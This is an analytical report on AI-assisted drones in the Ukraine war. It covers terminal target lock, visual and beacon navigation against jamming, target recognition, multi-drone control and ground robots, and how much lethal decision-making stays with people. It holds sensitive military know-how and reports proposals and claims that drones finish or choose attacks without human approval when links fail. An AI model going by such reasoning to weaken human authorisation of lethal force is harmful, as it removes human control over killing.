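Several pilots told Chivers that the developers logged and analysed data from the combat flights. Engineers were also on call for technical help during the trials, and teams could message them on Signal. The test pilot said his team constantly told the developers what worked, what didn't, and which features were useful. Pilots could supply information missing from the flight logs, such as what the drone was supposed to do or whether a feature was a nuisance.

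The developers then updated the software, and the teams downloaded the new version at the front without sending drones back to a factory. A Bumblebee already at the front could fly better the following week, and mission data from one brigade could improve the drones of all the others. The Khartia captain who integrates new technology told The New York Times that the Bumblebee's software, not its hardware, made it special. The captain said it was one of the few drones in Ukraine that worked straight out of the box, and that crews only had to add the explosive.

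The biggest change was that the Bumblebee became easier to fly. Serhii said that only a professional could get the first ones to fly, but by late 2025 a "newbie" could. For an army short of good pilots, that may matter as much as the resistance to jamming.

American soldiers later went through a similar cycle. Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026) reports that soldiers using the first version to chase other drones complained that they could not easily speed up or slow down just before a collision. Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley, of the Pentagon task force that buys counter-drone weapons, called controlling speed at that point the hardest part for any operator to master. The company added automatic speed control to the second version, and operators now make only small corrections.

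Software updates cannot give a drone a night camera or keep rain out of it. Developers may also lose the most useful flight data. If the link breaks before impact, anything the drone records after that is likely to be destroyed in the explosion, and the developers have to work out from another drone's video why it missed.

### What a 70 per cent hit rate is worth

In the pamphlet, the maker claimed a direct-hit rate of "over 70 per cent" for attacks in which the software steered the last stretch. The maker was selling the drone, and Chivers does not indicate whether the company counted every launch or only the attacks that reached target lock. A hit may also fail to kill or disable the target. The Bumblebee at Borysivka struck its building, but it is unknown whether it harmed the men inside. The armoured vehicle took two hits, and at 70 per cent a crew would need nearly three drones on average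 to score two.

Serhii had tested 15 drones from different makers that could finish an attack on their own, and he thought the Bumblebee was the best. His opinion carries more weight because few people can have tested so many, and his crews had to fight with whatever they picked. But he gave no scores, and he is not neutral, since his brigade was among those the venture had chosen.

The version of the Bumblebee that Ukrainian units flew in 2025 had no night camera, so it could fly only in daylight, which lasts about eight hours near Kupiansk in December. A Russian analyst who examined the design thought it was poorly protected against the weather. Khartia's captain and other technicians said that AI-enhanced weapons in general were brittle and less accurate than weapons controlled by a skilled pilot. The captain compared their progress with the technology to reaching the first floor of the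 Empire State Building.

Crews treated Bumblebees as scarce. Khartia saved them for important missions, mainly hunting artillery and supply vehicles behind Russian lines and carrying radio relays that let other drones fly farther. Other units used them to take packets of blood to medics in bunkers. Yet Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces had received tens of thousands by April 2026, according to a source close to the company cited in Rozouvan's *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*. Even 50,000 would be less than 2 per cent of the FPV drones that Ukraine made in 2025.

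### What the Russians learned from captured drones

Russian soldiers around Kupiansk and Kharkiv reported that the new drones flew smoothly through jamming and that the only sure way to stop one was to shoot it down. Two days after the strike on the armoured vehicle, the Center for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, a drone manufacturer near Moscow, issued an analysis of a Bumblebee recovered near the front. The center named the drone Marsianin, or "Martian", on the theory that it descended from Ingenuity, NASA's small Mars helicopter. The analyst thought the drone could fly complex routes in complete radio silence, without navigation systems or even a pilot.

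The following month, the Novorossiya Assistance Coordination Center, an ultranationalist group that trains and equips Russian soldiers, published a second, 49-page analysis. Its author, Aleksandr Lyubimov, found a photograph of a broken Bumblebee on Reddit. The user who posted it had retrieved the drone from rubbish thrown out at a Michigan National Guard site in late 2024. Lyubimov correctly concluded that the drone had some connection with the United States, that the Ukrainians were probably still testing it in combat, and that it could do more than it had yet shown. He also listed what he called childhood flaws, including the poor weatherproofing.

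The theory that the Bumblebee came from NASA's Mars helicopter programme had some basis, although no published reporting shows that it did. The helicopter, Ingenuity, had no satellites to navigate by, so it tracked its movement using pictures of the ground, and the Bumblebee's pamphlet describes navigation on the same principle. The claim that the drone flew without a pilot was also overstated. A Bumblebee can finish an attack in radio silence, but a person chooses the target first, and its makers credited its resistance to jamming partly to backup radio links and frequency-hopping signals.

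Lyubimov was too gloomy about defences. He saw no effective countermeasure and expected none soon, although soldiers were already shooting Bumblebees down and the drone could not attack at night. Both analysts had some incentive to raise alarm, since one worked for a drone maker and Lyubimov organises combat-drone exhibitions. They could also learn much less from a wreck about the drone's software than about the quality of its chips. One of the reports rated the chips as equal to those of the world's leading manufacturers, but Khartia attributed the drone's success to the software.

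Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer of what appears to be the same company near Moscow, returned to the subject in the newspaper Izvestia in June 2026. In *IPO на крови* ("An IPO on Blood"; Кузякин, 2026), he accuses Schmidt of testing forbidden AI for killing people near the front. No international convention forbids such weapons, and Kuzyakin builds drones for Russia. The suspicion that Schmidt stands to profit from the trials is harder to dismiss.

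### Later Bumblebees and the American market

Schmidt's company took its present name, Perennial Autonomy, in 2026. DRONELIFE (2026) reports that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force gave the company $5.2 million early that year to evaluate a second version, the Bumblebee V2. The Pentagon wanted the V2 mainly to ram small drones in the air. It has a swiveling camera instead of a fixed one, and additional sensors. Meanwhile, US forces had taken the first version to the war with Iran.

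In July, Janes watched soldiers of the 75th Ranger Regiment fly the V2 at Fort Benning, Georgia, which is the closest thing to independent observation of the Bumblebee's software. The V2 brought down target drones, but in a handful of cases it flew close and missed before it succeeded. In one low-level attack, it locked on to the target and then lost it. Operators said that the software struggled to pick out a drone against trees and did better against blue sky. Trees had also confused the AI targeting that a Khartia drone commander complained about in 2025. The misses show that recognition was still a weak point a year and a half after Kupiansk, but they do not refute the pamphlet's 70 per cent, because a small drone in flight is a harder target than a truck. Rowley said that the technology was improving markedly but was "definitely not there yet". He wanted to give it next to novices, whom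 he saw as its main beneficiaries, because the Rangers were experienced pilots and their results were little guide to how a beginner would do.

In August, the Pentagon ran a broader comparison, the second round of its Drone Dominance competition. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 drones from 19 companies. Perennial came first in the long-range category, in which all 11 drones reached 15 kilometres. Its entry was apparently a Bumblebee, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2*, which was published before the test and said that military operators would fly under electronic attack after a week's training. The first place is good evidence that the drone compares well with its rivals and that people can learn to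 use it quickly, but it doesn't show how often the drone hits its target.

The Pentagon afterwards ordered 8,000 drones from Perennial. In Terrill's *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026), the company says operators flew its entry by both day and night, so if the entry was a Bumblebee, the drone has overcome its worst shortcoming of 2025. Competition rules capped the price at $5,500. At that price and a 70 per cent hit rate, each hit would cost about $7,900 in drones, compared with $640 for the Vyriy FPV drone with TFL-1 at the same hit rate. American rules against Chinese components raise the price, and the Bumblebees sent to Ukraine may have cost much less, but a large price difference would explain why Khartia kept them for valuable targets.

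### The Hornet

The venture's other strike drone, the Hornet, has been more visible in the war in 2026. It has fixed wings spanning two metres and, like the Bumblebee, can recognise targets and steer its own final approach. In a pamphlet from early 2025, the maker advertised an 11-pound payload, a range of more than 90 miles and a future output of over 6,000 a month. By June 2026, *Inside Ukraine's most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon* (Udinmwen, 2026) was reporting a range of 200 kilometres with the same payload, an increase of more than a third.

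Ukrainian units use the Hornet for what they call middle strikes, about 35 to 300 kilometres behind the front, where Russian trucks had been fairly safe. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, credits it with opening the Russian rear to attack. The drone carries a Starlink terminal for satellite internet, and crews have sent it in large numbers against fuel tankers and supply trucks on roads through the occupied south. Farrell puts its price at about $5,000, while The Insider's *General AI* puts it at $10,000 to $11,000. Neither article gives a source for its figure.

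An unnamed Ukrainian defence source told Janes that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months (24 Канал, *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах*, 2026). That is over 3,300 a month, a little more than half the output promised in the pamphlet, although launches and production may differ. Most flew pre-programmed routes, and operators steered some directly.

The Hornet's software helps select targets as well as with the final approach. According to The Insider, it compares the camera picture with stored images of military equipment and looks for details such as black military number plates, tracks left by vehicles, and the letters V and Z that Russian troops paint on their vehicles. It ranks the possible targets and presents them to the operator, who confirms one. The Bumblebee similarly draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and other drones,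 often before the pilot has noticed them.

### Who chooses the target

Both arrangements keep a human in the loop, but that person chooses from what the software has detected, and the Hornet's software also suggests which target matters most. The source close to Perennial told Rozouvan that the company had deliberately built the Bumblebee not to be fully autonomous and did not support fully autonomous selection or attack of targets. UAS Vision's *Perennial Autonomy Gets $500 Million Pentagon Contract for Advanced C-UAS Systems* reports that the May 2026 announcement of the contract, which covers the Bumblebee, Merops and the Hornet, also leaves decisions about lethal force to soldiers.

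One report, in The Insider, contradicts this, stating that a Hornet that loses contact with its base selects and attacks a target itself. If so, the Hornet becomes fully autonomous whenever the link fails before someone approves a target. The article cites no source, and the claim may be a loose description of a drone that finishes an attack on a target someone has already approved. A test in which the link broke before approval would settle the matter, but no published account describes one.

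Schmidt's statements have shifted. In a televised appearance in 2024, he said it "would be terrible" to have an automatic weapon that made the decision on its own, and mentioned *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's film about a doomsday machine that nobody can stop. By 2026, in Gardels's interview *AI & Drones*, he expected people to be "on the loop" and not always in it, supervising and stepping in when something looked wrong but not necessarily authorising every shot. He still insisted that humans make the decisions for nuclear weapons.

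Part of this was a forecast that worried him, which he called the "asymmetry of restraint". If one side's drones wait for permission and the other's do not, he warned, the more cautious side may lose soldiers until it gives up its caution, as armies did with poison gas in the First World War. In 2024 he had pointed out that Russia and China had no doctrine of keeping people in the loop. But he also compared supervising drones without approving each shot to the way officers ordinarily delegate decisions to subordinates, which makes it sound much less alarming.

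He also argued that the link to the operator will be cut, and that a drone must then either become useless or finish the engagement alone. He said every serious military will choose to let it finish. In that answer, he did not distinguish between a drone whose operator has already picked the target, as Lipa had at Borysivka, and one that would have to pick its own, which the company's rule forbids.

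## Long-range drones that find their way and their target

Ukrainian units have modified the Hornet to fly up to about 250 kilometres. Other drones fly much farther, to refineries, depots and factories deep inside Russia, and they face difficulties long before the final approach. Chivers describes deep-strike drones as essentially slow cruise missiles. They spend hours in Russian airspace, zigzagging and often changing height to avoid air defences. Ukraine had high hopes for them in late 2023, but Russia had shut down GPS over the front and its own western territory, and weapons that relied on it were failing.

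### Why satellites were not enough

A satellite navigation receiver finds its position by timing signals from at least four satellites. Bronk and Watling explain in *Mass Precision Strike*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, that these signals are very weak, so an enemy can easily jam them. The enemy can also spoof them, so that the receiver calculates the wrong position. A receiver can compare signals from several systems, such as the American GPS and the Russian GLONASS. Russia's own forces need some of these systems, so it will rarely jam all of them, but it can do so for a limited period if it thinks the threat is serious enough.

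Long-range drones are hard to fly the way FPV teams fly theirs, with a navigator telling the pilot where to go. Radio links need a line of sight or a relay, and deep inside Russia the drone is far closer to Russian jammers than to a Ukrainian transmitter.

The usual fallback is inertial navigation, in which the drone starts from a known point and calculates its position from measurements of its own movement. Small errors build up. A drone whose heading is wrong by one degree throughout will be about 17 kilometres off course after 1,000 kilometres. Drones using this method therefore need an outside check on their position from time to time. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that without one, the error from the long flight carries over into the attack, and the weapon misses or hits something near the target.

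### Matching the ground to a map

Visual navigation provides that check by finding a drone's position from camera images instead of satellite signals. The idea is old; Bronk and Watling cite a 1988 paper on it. The New York company Vermeer sells a version that it calls a visual positioning system.

Brian Streem, Vermeer's founder, described how it works in an interview with NSIN (2024), a Pentagon office that works with start-ups. Ordinary and infrared cameras film the ground, and a small computer compares the footage with a three-dimensional terrain map stored on board. When it finds a match, it calculates the drone's position, which the autopilot uses as it would a GPS position. The system neither sends nor receives a signal, so there is nothing to jam or spoof. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Use Vermeer Optical Navigation System*, contractors supply the satellite imagery for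 the maps. The module also has inertial navigation, which presumably guides the drone between matches.

The Bumblebee tracks its movement over the ground without a stored map, so errors can accumulate as they do in inertial navigation. Each match with a stored map gives a new position, so an error over one forest need not affect later positions.

### From film sets to Kyiv

Streem studied film at New York University and ran a company that shot drone footage for productions such as *A Quiet Place* and *Spider-Man: Homecoming*. Directors wanted more precise shots, which led him to computer vision. In 2018 he closed the filming business, renamed the company Vermeer and started writing software for camera drones. Revenue dried up. In 2019 the director of a US Air Force start-up programme told him the military would be interested, which astonished him.

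During the pandemic, Streem emailed more than 50,000 people in the American military and, by his own count, spoke to about 2,000 of them over nine months. Many of them worried about depending on GPS. In late 2023, a Latvian company that was considering his system for long-range drones suggested that he take it to Ukraine. He took a train to Kyiv early in 2024 and wrote to officials on LinkedIn. One of them met him in a government office during a power cut and immediately began describing targets they were going to hit.

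By May 2024 Streem was telling NSIN that his system was already in combat. Vermeer kept testing prototypes on various drones over the following year and then released the VPS-212, a box weighing about a pound with two cameras and a small computer. It can determine its position at up to about 350 kilometres an hour, which is fast enough for most deep-strike drones but too slow for a proper cruise missile. By summer 2025, Vermeer's technicians were helping soldiers in several units that strike strategic targets in Russia to attach the boxes to drones.

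Streem and a Vermeer employee in Ukraine told Chivers that the modules had guided drones to verified hits. The company doesn't discuss particular strikes for security reasons, so outsiders don't know how many hits there were, who verified them or how many drones carrying the module got lost. The available evidence is the company's word and, more weakly, the willingness of several units to use the product.

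A drone that does not know where it is can attack only what it can already see. In DroneXL's *Vermeer Bets American Strike Drones Are Useless Without a GPS Replacement* (2026), Streem argues that the autonomous warfare everyone is paying for does not work without GPS. He is selling a GPS replacement, but Bronk and Watling agree with his underlying point.

### Other ways to reach a refinery

Much of Ukraine's deep-strike fleet may navigate without cameras. Fire Point, which makes the FP-1, says the drone carries out about 60 per cent of Ukraine's deep strikes inside Russia. Tom's Hardware reports that the FP-1 combines inertial and satellite guidance with an algorithm designed to resist spoofing.

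In July 2026, around seven FP-1s with longer wings flew more than 2,500 kilometres to a refinery at Omsk, in Siberia, and damaged two distillation units. Euromaidan Press' *A $50k Ukrainian drone just hit a refinery 2,500 km inside Russia* (2026) calls this version's guidance a mystery. It notes that satellite signals can be jammed and that inertial systems lose accuracy with distance, so something must have corrected the drones' course. That could have been a camera or satellite signals that got through.

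Accounts conflict on how the Liutyi, another drone used heavily in the campaign, navigates. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine flew drones almost to the Urals* says it uses AI and can therefore resist spoofing. Militarnyi's *Liutyi Drone Exceeded its Stated Range and Reached Refinery in Orsk, Russia* describes an inertial system with satellite correction. Both may be right about different batches, since the makers keep changing the drone.

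Russia has also taken up visual navigation. In *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, Murdoch (2026) relays a warning from the Ukrainian defence technology adviser Serhii Beskrestnov about the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed. If Beskrestnov is right that the images come from Google, getting the maps should not be a great obstacle for anyone who wants to copy the idea.

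### X-Drone and the fuel tank

Bronk and Watling found that such methods tend to bring a weapon over its target but are not accurate enough for a precise strike. The Ukrainian company X-Drone deals with this by adding target recognition. Its software helps a long-range drone navigate to an area such as a seaport. The software then searches the camera image for the kind of object it has been trained to find, such as a warship, a parked aircraft or a fuel tank, and steers the drone into it without a pilot.

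The founder, a physicist who asked Chivers not to name him, said a drone could fly 500 kilometres, miss by a little and waste the mission. "Now we train on an oil tank and it hits," he said.

A fuel tank suits this approach well because it is large, has a simple shape and does not move, so a month-old satellite picture still shows where it is. People can choose it before launch, and the software then has to find a tank at roughly the expected position. But a depot may contain dozens of similar tanks, and unless the planners have marked one, the software in effect picks among them. This hardly matters if the whole depot is a lawful target, but it is a serious problem if a navigation error has brought the drone to somebody else's tanks, which may match just as well.

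X-Drone's founder said the company had supplied Ukrainian units with more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons by late 2025. That total may include more than long-range drones, since the company has also developed quadcopters, some of which can attack people. The founder also said that drones with the software had hit fuel trains and expensive air-defence radars, which cleared routes for other drones.

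A pilot called Andrii told Chivers that he had flown more than 100 missions with X-Drone's software in 2025. His work was less automated than the seaport example. After reconnaissance flights had detected a valuable target, he flew a medium-range drone to the area and then handed control to the software. One sortie that autumn struck a mobile air-defence system, but Chivers does not report how many of the others hit anything. Andrii's account is good evidence that soldiers used the software routinely, but mostly for the same step that Underdog automates. The founder is the main source for the longer flights that end at a fuel tank with no pilot involved.

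### Which steps people still perform

Chomsky reports in *Ukraine says middle-strike drone operations are increasing pressure on Russian military infrastructure* that Ukraine's defence ministry treats deep strikes inside Russia as a separate category from middle strikes. In June 2026 the ministry explained how AI helps with middle strikes, at distances of up to 200 kilometres.

*Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) quotes the ministry as saying that, before take-off, a program calculates a route from the terrain, gaps in radar coverage and the estimated reach of Russian air defences. In flight, the drone compares its camera view with stored satellite images. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, an operator controls the drone at first and the software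 takes over at a designated map square. If the target is an air-defence position, the software then looks for a launcher or radar, puts the lock-on marker on it and guides the dive. The ministry added that the software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface and engine heat.

RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026) reports the ministry's figure of a fourfold increase within a few months in the destruction of equipment and supply routes at this depth. Software is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because during the same year Ukrainian units also modified cheap drones to fly several times as far and began sending them in large numbers.

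An officer of the Azov Corps, which helped start that campaign, explained to Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, how people direct the drones. Commanders divide the roads among units, and intelligence staff set priorities, such as a certain type of vehicle with a certain cargo. The drones then go out in what the officer called hunting mode. The software can recognise a target and attack it without the operator, which lets a crew launch several drones at once. The operator is therefore involved in the strike because of corps policy, not because the drone needs one. Under that policy only the operator decides to strike, but the officer also said that a person "usually" makes the decision, which leaves room for exceptions.

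In deep strikes, people make most of their decisions before launch. *Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes soldiers in a dark field setting up launch pads, checking flight plans on a laptop, and launching at least ten drones in about two hours. Fire Point's co-founder said planners had spent more than a week plotting a route around air defences for the Omsk raid. A deep-strike commander with the call sign Fidel told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Independent, that success depended on "the drones, the people and the planning".

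| Step | Middle strike | Deep strike on a fixed site |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | People set priorities; software and operator look for a match | People choose the site before launch |
| Planning the route | Software calculates it from intelligence data | Planners, probably with software |
| Launch | People | People |
| Navigation | Operator at first, then software | Software, using satellites, inertial sensors or cameras |
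| Recognising the target | Software, usually with an operator watching | Software on some drones; others fly to set coordinates |
| Approving the strike | Operator, by policy | People, normally before launch |
| Final approach | Software | Software |
| Checking the result | Often a second drone | People studying video and satellite images |

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in August 2026 that Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision and that it wanted machine vision on every drone, according to ArmyInform's *Smart Weapons* (2026). The ministry's own *Smart weapons* states that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and attacking a target. When a drone is out of contact over Russia, that decision may be hours old by the time the drone arrives, compared with about a minute old for an Underdog locked on from 2,000 metres. A refinery will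 still be there by then, but a ship may have left its berth and another taken its place.

### Old maps and bad weather

Visual navigation needs a view of the ground that matches the map. Low cloud can hide the ground, and snow covers roads and field edges, although Streem says his system works in snow and at night. Over water there is almost nothing to match. Streem told NSIN in 2024 that Vermeer was getting very good results over water, but the company has since been developing a second system, for the US Air Force, that navigates by the stars when a drone is above cloud or over water.

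Monotonous land causes similar trouble, according to the Russian expert Vyacheslav Pshikhopov in *Эксперт раскрыл, в каких условиях бессильна навигация дрона с помощью ИИ* ("Expert reveals the conditions in which AI drone navigation is powerless"), a report by Zvezda, the Russian defence ministry's television channel. A drone on a long flight may cross a lot of forest and steppe with few landmarks, and must then rely on its inertial system until it reaches a river or a town.

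Maps also go out of date as builders add roads and warehouses, and as floods and logging change the outlines of rivers and woods. One new building should not matter much if the rest of the scene still matches the map. The target itself is more likely to have changed, partly because of the war. After several raids, a refinery may have burnt-out tanks, new netting and smoke over the object the software is meant to identify.

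Russian troops have painted trucks with zebra stripes to confuse recognition software. Bronk and Watling warn that image recognition without human oversight or outside data is vulnerable to decoys and camouflage. The ministry claimed that its software can tell decoys from real targets but gave no error rate.

None of this protects a drone from guns and missiles. The Azov officer estimated that jamming made up only about 10 per cent of Russian measures against drones, and that the rest were things like nets, interceptor drones and men with shotguns posted along the roads. Russia intercepts most of Ukraine's long-range drones.

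### Checking a strike from far away

Ukraine has to rely largely on satellite images and videos that residents post to assess strikes deep inside Russia, whereas at the front another drone can usually film the result. After a strike in November 2026, Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Damaged Primary Refining and Reforming Units at Kuibyshev Oil Refinery* (2026) used satellite images to identify damaged processing units and fires among the storage tanks. The Omsk refinery suspended sales on a commodity exchange the day after the raid there, which suggested that the damage was serious.

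Totals are harder to trust. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) reports that the month's attacks affected around 60 per cent of Russia's refining capacity, but an affected refinery can keep working, and the Russians repair the damage. President Zelenskyy said in June that long-range drones had struck more than 356,000 Russian targets in a year, which would be about 975 a day. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says Ukraine launches hundreds almost every day, and most of those never arrive, so Zelenskyy's figure probably includes strikes by shorter-range drones.

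Pictures of a burning refinery also do not show whether the drone navigated by camera or by satellite, or whether it hit the tank its planners intended. Failures would be more informative, but most go unobserved. It is hard to tell from Kyiv whether a drone drifted off course and fell in a forest or was shot down by the Russians.

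## One operator and several machines

An FPV drone needs a pilot for its whole flight, unlike a long-range drone, which can fly for hours without one. The New York Times reports that at common distances from the front, more than 20 minutes often pass between launch and final approach. A pilot who flies one drone after another can therefore make about three attacks an hour. At the 43 per cent hit rate of Jajcay's team, that means about 1.3 hits an hour. When Russian soldiers slip through the lines in large numbers, some escape between sorties.

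Target lock saves little of this time because it covers only the end of the flight. Developers have therefore also automated take-off, the flight to the target area and the wait there. Heavy bombers, for example, may fly 35 to 60 kilometres to their targets, which takes more than 25 minutes each way. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies such bombers, uses route-planning software so that one pilot can operate up to five. The pilot connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike. If the bombers arrive one after another, the pilot can handle all five in less time than one round trip takes.

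### Pasika

Pasika, Ukrainian for "apiary", does something similar for small drones. The Ukrainian company Sine Engineering built it around small radio modems that serve as beacons. The system compares the arrival times of signals from several known positions. If one signal arrives early relative to another, the drone must be closer to the beacon that sent it, and enough of these comparisons determine the drone's position. Pasika updates each drone's position and height several times a second.

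A nearby beacon's signal is much harder to jam than a distant satellite's. Sine's co-founder Andriy Chulyk says in Hambling's *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders* (Forbes, 2025) that the method is "not centimeter-accurate" but keeps a drone under control when GPS fails. The method still depends on radio, and the drone must stay within range of the beacons, so it wouldn't work for a flight as long as the one to Omsk.

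The operator picks areas on a map and launches the drones together or in sequence. Pasika flies them there, keeps them apart and makes them hover. The operator can then look through any drone's camera, choose a target and take control for the attack, or use another company's terminal guidance for the last stretch.

Sine's founders insist that Pasika is neither an autonomous swarm nor an AI controller. That seems fair for FPV attacks, but other uses leave less for people to do. Hambling reports that heavy drones can use Pasika to deliver supplies, lay mines on roads at night and bomb buildings or firing positions that someone has already located. A person chooses the target for these bombings, but perhaps well before the drone drops its bomb.

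### A practice attack with five drones

In the summer of 2025, Chivers watched Sine train pilots near a village. The pilots had come straight from the front for a course lasting several days. Pavlo, a former infantryman who is Sine's liaison with combat brigades, coached them. The pilots took turns using an app to send drones to a point on the map. The quadcopters took off by themselves, flew about a mile and hovered together. Tablets showed the view from each one while the pilots kept their hands off the controls.

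For the final exercise, a pilot with the call sign Kara had her team gather two drones over a field, and another team sent three more. Kara said that once the drones were in place, pilots would take manual control to practise a massed attack. The app also lets pilots pass drones to one another, so whoever is free can attack with the next one.

At its top speed of about 70 miles an hour, a small attack drone covers a mile in less than a minute. One pilot could probably attack with all five waiting drones within ten minutes, while five separate sorties of 20 minutes each would take an hour and 40 minutes. But hovering drains the battery, and these drones can stay in the air only for minutes, so they cannot wait long for a target. One proposed solution is to store them in boxes near the front and launch them when the Russians attack. Chivers notes that a person or an AI system could then command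 them.

The session involved five drones and two teams on a quiet test range. According to The New York Times, one pilot can manage dozens of drones through take-off, flight and hovering. But Hambling wrote in November 2025 that actual users were flying small numbers, and Chulyk spoke of dozens as still to come.

The other co-founder, Andriy Zvirko, says Pasika makes operations three to five times more efficient than ordinary FPV flying, but he does not define efficiency. The timings above make the claim plausible if he means attacks per pilot per hour. A gain in hits per drone would be harder to explain, because a person still flies the attack or hands it to somebody else's guidance module. Sine also says that over 100 manufacturers have built its modems or some Pasika features into their drones, but that doesn't show how many crews use Pasika to fly several drones at once.

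By August 2026, Chulyk estimated that reconnaissance made up 70 to 80 per cent of the demand for autonomy, according to a report by the defence outlet Oboronka that Euromaidan Press summarized. With Sine's modules, a small camera drone flies to an observation point, works for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, and the operator only has to turn the camera. He estimated that attack drones that could find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000 each, compared with about $700 for a piloted night FPV drone with target lock. Each swarm drone would have to do the work of three or four of the cheaper ones to pay for itself. Sine and The Fourth Law, which sells target-lock modules, each recommend what they sell. Sine says one automated FPV drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions, while The Fourth Law prefers to improve cheap drones.

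### Swarmer's teams of three

Serhii Kupriienko and Alex Fink founded Swarmer in 2023 to write software that lets drones divide an attack among themselves. Ukrainian units began using it in combat in April 2024. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says the software is designed to manage up to 690 drones. By September 2025, Swarmer had tested it with up to 25 and was preparing a test with 100. A typical mission used one reconnaissance drone and two bombers that each carried up to 25 small bombs.

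The crew also has three people: an operator, a planner and a navigator. Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that such missions used to take nine. If those nine were flying three drones, the software has cut the crew from three people per drone to one. That is a large reduction for an army short of soldiers, but it is still far from one person commanding dozens of drones.

People choose the area and the targets. The operator marks targets in the reconnaissance drone's video, orders the strike and can abort the mission. The software then works out when each bomber should attack, based on its distance from the target, its remaining battery and the bombs it carries. The bombers keep attacking until the software recognises that the target has been destroyed. The software therefore also does part of the last step of the kill chain, which people do for most of the other weapons described so far.

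To limit the risk of jamming, the operator can transmit to the drones only once a minute. The operator may therefore have to wait nearly that long to send an order to abort, even when the link is working.

Swarmer's mission count rose from more than 70,000 in September 2025 to over 82,000 in October, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025). It had passed 100,000 by spring 2026, and the company still reported "more than 100,000" in its November results statement (Swarmer, 2026). It's unclear what counts as a mission. A Ukrainian officer told the Journal that his unit had used the technology more than 100 times. Reaching 70,000 would take 700 such units, so either some units use it far more or the company also counts flights without a coordinated group.

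Groups may have grown since 2025. According to UNITED24 Media, Swarmer says real deployments have involved more than ten drones. In interviews collected in Kryzhanivska's *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026), Kupriienko said Swarmer had spent the previous six or seven months preparing its software for groups of ten or more FPV drones. Neither statement shows how often crews fly that many. Larger groups also need more radio traffic, and SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that early missions overloaded the networks.

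### Robots on the ground

Militarnyi's *Swarmer Acquires Ukrainian UGV Manufacturer Ratel Robotics* (2026) reports that Swarmer agreed in September 2026 to buy the ground-robot maker Ratel Robotics for up to $224 million. Swarmer had first put its software on ground robots about two years earlier, but navigation was still a major obstacle.

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartia Brigade attacked near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with ground robots and aerial drones but no infantry. People steered the machines remotely. This kept soldiers out of Russian fire, but the assault still needed operators, and a robot that lost its link could no longer be steered.

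Driving is harder to automate than flying because craters and wrecks that a drone passes over can stop a ground robot. Oleh Fedoryshyn of DevDroid, a Ukrainian robot maker, said Tesla needed ten years to make its autopilot work even on roads with lane markings, according to Euromaidan Press, citing Oboronka. DevDroid's robots cross only short stretches without a link to the operator, who then takes over again.

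TENCORE, another Ukrainian company, wants its robots to cover longer stretches. It makes the TerMIT, which Ukrainian troops use to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded. In July 2026 it showed a navigation module called AI KIT, which looks for a path or for tracks left by other vehicles and assesses whether the robot can get through. The module only has to determine whether an obstacle blocks the way, not whether it is a fallen tree or a burnt-out car. At night and in bad weather it uses a thermal camera. If the robot gets stuck, it follows preset rules.

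Soldiers of the Achilles Brigade took TerMITs with the module on a combat mission in late August 2026, along a route that took 17 hours. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026), which is based on the manufacturer's account, repeats TENCORE's claim that this was the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles. It does not give the distance or say how long the software was driving.

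TENCORE's statements leave some doubt about how far its robots can go alone. In November its chief executive, Maksym Vasylichenko, said that a robot with AI KIT can detect the loss of its signal and continue its mission. In December the company said it was still working on robots that keep moving without an operator, communications or GPS, which most of the missions requested by its customers require. Perhaps the module can get a robot through a jammed stretch of a prepared route but can't yet handle a whole journey without help.

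The claim that AI KIT saves over 30 per cent of vehicles comes from Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026). Vasylichenko was passing on an audio message from a commander, who had cited his own unit's statistics. Militarnyi gives no numbers of missions or losses, and the percentage could mean two things. If a unit normally lost 50 of every 100 robots, cutting losses by 30 per cent would reduce that to 35, while saving 30 of every 100 robots would reduce it to 20.

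The sample must also have been small, because TENCORE had delivered only a little over 20 kits. Even if the commander's unit had 20 of them, 30 per cent would be six robots. Commanders may also have chosen different routes for the robots with the module. The 210 kits that TENCORE plans to deliver next could be a much better test, if units record the losses of robots with and without the kits.

According to Euromaidan Press, Yevhen Lesin of the Nemesis brigade warned in the same Oboronka report that launching drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and increases the number of people needed.

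### What would count as a swarm

Kupriienko defines a swarm as a group of machines in which each one has full information about all the others and can make decisions independently, with no leader or single point of failure. If the enemy shoots one down, the rest change their approach or take over its job without waiting for a person. People often use the word much more broadly, for any large group of drones, including the hundreds that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities in one night.

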